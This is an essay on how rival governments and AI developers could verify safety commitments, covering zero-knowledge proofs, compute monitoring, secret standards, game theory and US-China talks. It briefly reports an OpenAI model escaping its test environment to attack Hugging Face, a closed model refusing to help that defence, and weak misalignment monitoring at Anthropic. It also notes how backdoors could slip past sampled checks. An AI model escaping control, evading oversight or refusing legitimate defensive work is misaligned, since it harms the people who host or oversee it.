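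In *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol*, Glaser, Barak and Goldston proposed never measuring the secret, so as to rely on the barrier as little as possible. A game with marbles shows how this works. Alice has two cups with 37 marbles each and wants to prove to Bob that the numbers are equal without revealing them. She secretly puts 63 marbles into each of two buckets. Bob decides which cup goes into which bucket, then counts the marbles in both buckets. He finds 100 in each, so he learns that the cups held the same number of marbles but not what that number was.

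Suppose Alice cheats, and the second cup holds only 30 marbles. She can put 70 marbles into one bucket and hope that Bob empties the second cup into it. He has a 50% chance of choosing the other bucket, and then he counts 93 and 107. Alice's chance of going undetected for five rounds is one in 32, or about 3%.

In the real protocol, warheads replace the cups and arrays of neutron detectors replace the buckets. Glaser (2015) describes the steps in a set of slides. The host secretly preloads the detectors with the negative of an image of a reference warhead. The inspector chooses at random which array goes behind the reference warhead and which behind the object under inspection. A neutron beam then adds each object's image to the negative. If the objects are identical and the host was honest, both arrays show the same blank result. *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification*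 (2014), published in *Nature*, reports calculations in which the method reliably detected objects with material removed, while revealing nothing about a genuine warhead.

The protocol shows only that two objects are the same. Inspectors still need to know that the reference warhead is real, for example by picking it themselves from a missile on active duty. Proofs like FlashProve's have the same limit. The reference is the tested model, and the proof shows that users get that model, but the test has to establish that the model is safe.

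The comparison with warheads is less helpful after the inspection, because a dismantled warhead is gone, but a developer that deletes a model may still have a copy. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) notes that inspectors under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles could tell missile types apart by their neutrons, but that no comparable measurement reveals a harmful AI system before it does harm.

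### Rules that leave physical traces

Proposals for verifying international agreements on AI often start with computing power because it leaves physical traces. An Nvidia H100 chip performs at most about 10^15 operations a second, and perhaps 40% of that in training. A developer would need about 29,000 of them to perform 10^26 operations in 100 days, and they would draw roughly 20 megawatts. Inspectors can count that many chips and measure the electricity they use.

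*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* presents its limits on training compute as a compromise. Ideally, a dangerous model would need international approval of its safety case, a structured argument that the system is safe, but the science of AI safety is too immature for that.

Baker and colleagues arrange verification mechanisms in six layers, so that a cheater would have to defeat several at once. Some mechanisms are built into the chips, and some rely on people, including whistleblowers. Others are outside devices, such as sensors that measure physical signals and taps that record network traffic, which have the advantage that an inspector can bring them along. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to record everything that passes between a computing cluster and the outside world, without requiring both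 sides to trust the same processor. The recording would be evidence of how the cluster was used, but someone would still have to work out from it whether the developer followed the rules.

Rules about how a developer trains or tests a model are much harder to check, because a data centre uses the same electricity whether or not the developer filtered its data. Zero-knowledge proofs could help in principle. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) reports proving times of 15.7 to 130.6 seconds per 512 tokens of training, for models with 0.125 to 13 billion parameters. At the slower speed, a single prover would need about 240,000 years to cover a training run of 30 trillion tokens.

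Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues would therefore check only a sample of training steps. The developer first publishes a commitment to its data, its model's architecture and its starting weights. During training it publishes hashes of intermediate results. An auditor's device records the traffic between the machines, because otherwise the developer could invent consistent records of a training run that never took place. The auditor then picks steps at random, and the developer proves in zero knowledge that the promised procedure produced the recorded results.

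They estimate that this would add 2% to 10% to the cost of training. For zero-knowledge proofs, they cite an estimate by Baker and colleagues of about 500,000 times the normal cost. The two figures aren't directly comparable because the lower one leaves out the cost of producing the proofs. The lower figure is also a forecast, as the team expects a proof of concept to take about three years. The design doesn't cover reinforcement learning or models that use only some of their parameters at a time, so it would not yet work for Kimi K2 or many other leading models.

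Sampling works well against large violations. A developer that used forbidden data in 1% of its training steps would have about a 5% chance of escaping detection in 300 random checks. If it did so in one step out of 100,000, the chance would be 99.7%. A rule against training on a large stolen database is therefore much easier to verify than a rule against planting a backdoor, which may take very little data.

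Temporarily banning all training and checking that data centres run only approved models would be simpler. Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification*, calls this less technically demanding than checking training, but warns against relying on it alone. David (in Somerville) (2026), in *Recent work on AI workload verification*, judges that the tools for either approach aren't ready. A pause agreed today would probably mean switching data centres off and monitoring them with inspectors and satellites. David is not an expert, but the three-year forecast for training proofs also suggests that the tools aren't ready.

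Even a numerical rule can be hard to check from outside. OpenAI's chief scientist has proposed limits on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Kaplan (2026) welcomes the idea in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, but points out that the loss doesn't depend on the later stage, in which models learn skills such as writing code. To confirm a company's figure, an outsider would need the model and the text used to measure the loss, or a proof of the calculation.

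*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) warns that studies of verification could serve as a guide for evaders. That risk gives inspectors a reason to keep the timing of checks or the exact position of a sensor confidential, but it doesn't justify hiding the rule that the sensor is there to enforce.

### When the safety requirement itself is secret

Most of these proposals assume that both sides know the safety requirement and that only the models, data or chips are secret. The table shows what an outsider who can't read the requirement could still learn from each method.

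| Method | What an outsider could still learn | What the outsider has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Commitment | That nobody has changed the requirement since a certain date | Whoever later opens it and compares the codes |
| Zero-knowledge proof about the rule | That every company faced the same rule, and selected facts such as a minimum pass mark | The people who graded the answers |
| Proof of a model's replies | That users get the model that passed | The proof software |
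| Attester | Whether the requirement is strict and which dangers it covers | The attester's skill and independence |
| Joint test | How the model does on the outsider's own questions | That users get the same model |
| Secure computing environment | The same, with the questions kept secret | The chip maker and the grading program |
| Measuring compute | How much computing power a developer used | That there are no hidden data centres |

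Joint tests, secure computing environments and measurements of compute work because they do not use the secret requirement. The outsider substitutes a test or limit of its own, and so learns about the model but not whether the developer kept its word. The two cryptographic methods at the top of the table do concern the requirement, but they cannot show whether it is sensible. Only an attester who has read the text can judge that, because a foolish rule can also stay unchanged, be applied consistently and have a high pass mark.

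The methods work better together. A standards body could publish a hash of its requirement and let one expert from each side read the text. The experts would report which dangers the requirement covers, who writes the questions and how often a developer may retake the test. A proof of the model's replies could then connect the test result to the product. Only this last step needs technology that is still experimental.

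A hash can also test good faith. In economic theory, outsiders have little reason to assume the worst about a party that stays silent when disclosure is expensive. But publishing a hash costs almost nothing and reveals none of the text, so neither expense nor secrecy is a good reason to withhold it. A standards body that hasn't published one may not have thought of it, or may not care what foreigners believe. If it refuses a request for one, though, foreigners have more reason for suspicion than the missing text alone would give them.

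## Trust between AI developers and between governments

A developer or government that believes its rival is holding back may hold back too. If it can't tell, it may press on, even if it would prefer that everybody slowed down.

### How much trust restraint requires

Suppose two sides each choose whether to race ahead or show restraint, for example by withholding a powerful model until it passes a demanding safety test. If both show restraint, each gets a payoff of 4. If only one does, it gets 0, because the other side takes the lead and the danger remains. A side that races gets 3 whatever the other side does.

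| Your choice | Your rival holds back | Your rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 4 | 0 |
| Race | 3 | 3 |

If the rival holds back with probability p, restraint is worth 4p on average, which is more than the 3 from racing only if p is above 75%. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after a story about hunters who can catch a stag together or a hare alone. Both sides prefer joint restraint to a race, but if each is only 70% sure that the other will hold back, both will race.

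An unpublished standard can easily make this difference. Suppose a government is 90% sure that its rival's developers obey their national standard, but only 80% sure that the standard demands real restraint. The chance that the rival holds back is 72% (0.9 × 0.8), so the government races. If it could read the standard and found it strict, the chance would rise to 90% and restraint would be worth 3.6. If it found the standard lax, it would race and get 3. On average it would get 3.48 (0.8 × 3.6 + 0.2 × 3), which is 0.48 more than it gets without access to the text.

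Early detection reduces the trust a government needs. If inspections let it notice a rival racing soon enough to catch up, holding back while the rival races might be worth 2 instead of 0. Restraint would then be the better choice whenever the rival is more than 50% likely to hold back. The government in the example, which puts that likelihood at 72%, would hold back without having read the standard.

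The model leaves out a good deal, most importantly that racing against a rival that holds back is probably worth more than racing against one that doesn't. If the first is worth 5 and the second is worth 1, racing is always worth 1 more than restraint, however likely the rival is to hold back. Publishing standards can't help in that case, because the two sides would race even if they trusted each other completely.

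There are also more than two developers. If three rivals decide independently and each is 90% likely to hold back, the chance that all three do is 73%, just below the threshold. But real rivals meet repeatedly and can punish a broken promise, and a developer that holds back alone still avoids the lawsuits and lost customers that a dangerous product might bring.

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman modelled teams that can skimp on safety to build advanced AI first. They found that the danger increases as teams learn more about each other's capabilities, because a team that knows it is slightly behind has a strong reason to skimp on safety. This is a better argument for disclosing safety rules and test results than for disclosing how fast a developer is moving.

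### The Seoul commitments

The best-known public promises of restraint by AI companies are the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which 16 companies signed at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Four more joined later. The signatories promised to publish a safety framework by February 2025 that would set thresholds for intolerable risk. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below those thresholds.

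Under the commitments, companies may withhold details that would increase risk, or that would reveal more sensitive commercial information than the benefit to society justifies. They should still share these details with trusted bodies, including their home governments. Foreign governments therefore have no claim to the evidence they would most want to see.

In December 2025, METR, a Californian non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, counted 12 companies with published frameworks among the 20 that had signed the commitments. None of the 12 was Chinese, although Zhipu AI (now Z.ai), MiniMax and 01.AI had all signed. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, written in autumn 2025, called compliance patchy worldwide and found that no Chinese signatory had fulfilled the commitments. The later count of published safety tests, which covered Z.ai and MiniMax up to September 2026,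 suggests that disclosure was still rare.

American signatories have mostly kept their promise to publish a framework, but the promise to stop is harder to keep. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause on its own if it couldn't make a model safe enough, arguing that a pause by one developer while others continued could leave the world less safe. This is the reasoning of the stag hunt, and Anthropic had probably done more than any other company to promote such commitments. A Chinese observer could reasonably conclude that American promises of restraint depend on what competitors do.

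### The pledges of 17 Chinese companies

China's AI Industry Alliance, part of the research academy CAICT, released a separate set of safety commitments in December 2024. Seventeen major companies signed, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent. According to AI Frontiers, these closely mirror the Seoul commitments. Most of China's leading developers had not signed in Seoul, so the domestic pledges brought in new companies.

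The alliance's pledges reappeared in July 2025 at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, under the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA). The revised text put slightly more emphasis on international cooperation and on preventing risks from the most advanced models. Several important companies were missing from this second round, most notably DeepSeek.

Nobody has given a public reason for DeepSeek's absence. It might have objected to the new wording, or it might not have bothered to sign again. Not signing again doesn't cancel its first pledge. But it is a bad sign that the best-known Chinese developer didn't sign just as the pledges began to cover the gravest risks in a little more detail.

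There has been little public evidence since then. In July 2025, Concordia AI and Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institute that also builds its own models, published a detailed framework for managing such risks. The laboratory released test results at the same time and used Inspect, a testing program from the UK AI Security Institute. A foreign expert can therefore understand much of how the laboratory tests models, but its work doesn't show what the companies that signed the pledges have done.

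### What American developers and agencies withhold

American developers publish more than Chinese ones, but outsiders also have to take important parts of their evidence on trust. METR's two reviews of Anthropic in the autumn of 2026 show how much a reader can miss.

On 20 October METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment, where a model pursues goals its developers didn't intend. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do such harm. It gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training. It called the company's risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

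Some examples that Anthropic left out of the public report led METR to conclude that the company's monitoring was weaker than someone who read only that report would have thought.

METR's second review, on 5 November, used internal data to assess how fast Anthropic's models were improving. METR estimated that on well-specified tasks they were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the acceleration probably came from AI helping with the research. METR added that Anthropic's August risk report had understated this acceleration. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers speed up too.

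Anthropic's reason is serious because it is close to the danger that Armstrong and colleagues described. But it would apply just as well to a Chinese developer that wanted to hide its training methods. Anthropic's secrecy is easier to accept because METR saw the evidence and published criticism of the company anyway. METR depends on companies for access, though, and the Chinese government would presumably see it as an American organisation. METR's conclusion may also have reduced Beijing's trust, because every rival learned from it that a leading American developer was speeding up.

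Governments keep some results secret as well. The US National Nuclear Security Administration tests Anthropic's models for nuclear and radiological risks, and Anthropic said in its 2025 report on Claude Opus 4 that it doesn't publish the results. The questions are dangerous to publish, but that doesn't justify withholding the pass mark or whether a model met it. In May 2024 the UK institute published results for five leading models under colour names such as Red and Purple, so readers learned that all five were easy to jailbreak but not who had developed them. CAICT has likewise withheld the names of most of the models it tests.

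Recent American and European rules allow developers to redact what they publish. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and a report on each new frontier model. Developers may redact information where necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they can without undermining that protection, and keep the unredacted text for five years.

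The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI relies more on the regulator. Companies that sign it give the European AI Office their complete safety frameworks and model reports. The public gets summaries at most, which leave out sensitive commercial information and details that would weaken the safeguards if published.

Under both the American and European rules, an outsider can read the requirement but not all of the evidence of compliance. With GB/T 45652, outsiders had trouble getting even the requirement. The American and European rules make a promise easier to check, because a reader who knows the requirement can at least ask about a specific gap. But a foreign government still has to rely on the word of the developer or of an authority in a rival country.

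### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The American and Chinese governments held one formal meeting on AI in Geneva in May 2024. At a summit in Beijing in May 2026, they agreed to resume talks. In July, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reported former American officials' view that the talks would give Washington valuable insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. That may well be true, but it also gives Chinese negotiators a reason to say as little as possible.

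China and the United States discussed AI during trade consultations in New York in September. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described the exchanges as candid, in-depth and constructive. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reported a proposal for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that threaten national security.

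President Trump then lowered expectations hours before he met President Xi in Washington, writing that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed, according to Naharnet's *Trump says China, US both opposed to AI guardrails* (2026). *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (Wu, 2026) reported that the governments nonetheless agreed at the summit to set up a communication channel for AI incidents and to hold a dialogue in November on the technology's risks and benefits.

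On 10 November the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the two sides in the dialogue to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This is the closest the governments have come to sharing tests. But a best practice can be as general as advice to test early and often. Neither government is known to have agreed to share standards, test questions or results.

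The incident channel is also incomplete. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) pointed out that public statements didn't specify who would staff it or what would happen after an alert. According to Asia Society, an OpenAI model escaped from its test environment in July 2026 and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Officials could argue either way about whether Washington should report such an incident to Beijing. Without a threshold for reporting, a year with no alerts could mean that nothing serious happened or that something did and nobody thought they had to report it.

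Chinese negotiators seem to be aware of the problem. 玉渊谭天's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from an account linked to the state broadcaster, cited people close to the Chinese side on what it wanted from the November AI dialogue with the United States. Its aims were shared definitions of major risk and serious loss of control, and rules on which incidents to report, how quickly, with what information, and what should happen if a country failed to report one.

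When Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, they agreed that it would be good to have "at least minimum guardrails". Trump added that they hadn't discussed what the minimum was, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). By early December neither government seemed to have announced a separate November session of the dialogue. In October China's foreign ministry had declined to give a date and referred a journalist to the responsible department.

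Bessent reported a further understanding from Shenzhen, on military AI, and his account shows the problem with an unpublished agreement. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" made with the technology, then described the agreement as covering major military operations. A drone that picks a single target on its own would violate the first version but possibly not the second. Publishing the agreement's wording would settle which version the two presidents accepted.

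### China's account of its openness

Chinese officials don't accept that their country is the secretive one. When the Chinese foreign ministry's spokesperson was asked in November about an American agreement with nine other countries on AI supply chains, the spokesperson called AI the common wealth of humanity and criticised "closed and exclusive" circles. Xi had centred his July speech at the World AI Conference on openness. Kristy Loke, who studies China's AI governance, wrote for Asia Society that this openness goes beyond open-weight models. In her account, Beijing wants Chinese companies to keep sharing know-how and infrastructure so that others can build and own AI systems.

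At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs and a leading figure in CnAISDA, argued that open-source AI is safer because more people can examine it and find its faults. Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist who chaired an international report on AI safety, replied that criminals could misuse open models too. But he granted that outsiders could spot problems in DeepSeek's model more easily than in ChatGPT.

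This is a good argument as far as behaviour is concerned, and no American company lets outsiders download its best models. Openness can also help security directly. According to Loke, Hugging Face used the Chinese model GLM-5.2 to defend itself against an attack in July after a closed American model refused to help.

But a model's weights show little about the rules its developer followed, and Loke's account of Chinese openness does not include the texts of safety standards. This openness also depends on decisions that Beijing may change, since the draft export controls would require a licence for future open releases of the most advanced models.

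Chinese experts also have complaints about American conduct. Alvin Wang Graylin, who attended the conference for Asia Society, met people who were willing to cooperate but doubted that the United States would honour an agreement. Several developers told him that American limits on chips made safety worse, because a company short of computing power is more likely to cut back on testing. They have an obvious interest in saying so, but a shortage of chips probably does affect testing.

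### Three views on what should come first

Some people think no government should rely on a rival's safety commitment unless it can read the rules and inspect compliance. Aaron Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit that considers advanced AI a threat to human survival, come close to this position. Their 2025 draft treaty would have the United States and China limit AI training. It includes written thresholds and extensive verification because the two sides don't trust each other.

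The best precedent for readable rules is the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. Its text was public, its inspections continued for 13 years, and the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed 2,692 missiles under it, although neither trusted the other much. The Seoul commitments are a smaller example. Many companies failed to keep them, but outsiders could establish this because the promises were public.

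Others think engagement has to come first, because written rules depend on the knowledge it produces. Graylin supports this view with the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, in which the American and Soviet navies agreed how their ships should signal and behave near each other. He proposes a shared vocabulary for incidents and a set of tests that both countries recognise. Several people in Shanghai told him, unprompted, that they would support an international standard for safety evaluation modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) also argues for regular contact, because officials who first speak during an emergency are likely to misunderstand each other.

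Graylin also describes the sceptics' reply that Beijing gives up little in any of its offers, while the concessions it wants, such as taking companies off American sanctions lists, would transfer real capability. They add that cooperation could make a safety agenda that is largely about controlling information look respectable. Graylin agrees with them about Beijing's motives but thinks they are wrong about the consequences, because even a self-interested arrangement could give outsiders something new to verify.

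Engagement also requires a suitable counterpart on each side. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) found that CnAISDA mainly represents China abroad and doesn't seem set up to test models itself. AI Frontiers reported later that year that CnAISDA had no dedicated staff or budget. Shanghai AI Laboratory has the technical skill, but Paul Triolo, also writing for Asia Society, found little public evidence that the laboratory can demand access to other companies' models before release. Graylin sees no American office that could carry out a technical agreement and no political coalition that would sustain one.

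A third group would put technical checks ahead of any published text. Baker and colleagues supply most of the material for this view, though they don't argue that texts are unnecessary. They start from the assumption that the other side may lie, and could publish an excellent standard and then ignore it. Measuring how much computing power a data centre used, or testing a model's weights, doesn't depend on anyone's honesty. On this view, a government that can measure the dangerous activity directly has little need for its rival's published standards.

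### Where the three views part

The disagreement is partly about how quickly a check would catch a violation. In the example at the start, early detection lowered the trust required from 75% to 50%, but only because the government still had time to catch up. If a rival could gain a decisive lead in a month, quarterly inspections would be almost worthless, and governments would need either continuous monitoring or much more trust. If the lead took years to build, slow inspections like those in the missile treaty might be enough.

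Supporters of technical checks also have to assume that the checks can reach the most dangerous systems. If most of the danger comes from models that companies use only internally, inspectors need access to the companies' buildings and staff. A government is unlikely to grant that access without a written agreement, so the third view would depend on the first.

The case for engagement assumes that talks lead to disclosure, and the coming year should provide some evidence. If the American and Chinese governments publish a definition of a serious incident, or recognise even one common test, Graylin's approach will have produced a text that outsiders can use. If they meet several more times and publish only general phrases, the sceptics will have the stronger case. The exchanges so far slightly favour the sceptics, but the channel is only a few months old.

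Finally, all three views assume that both governments prefer joint restraint to a lead. Trump said in Shenzhen that he would not allow strong regulations that sought to control and suppress the technology, and Bessent called America's lead the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. According to AI Frontiers, China's government also gives AI development and economic growth priority over the most extreme risks. These statements don't prove that either side would race against a rival it knew was holding back. But if they would, readable standards and better tests would not stop them.
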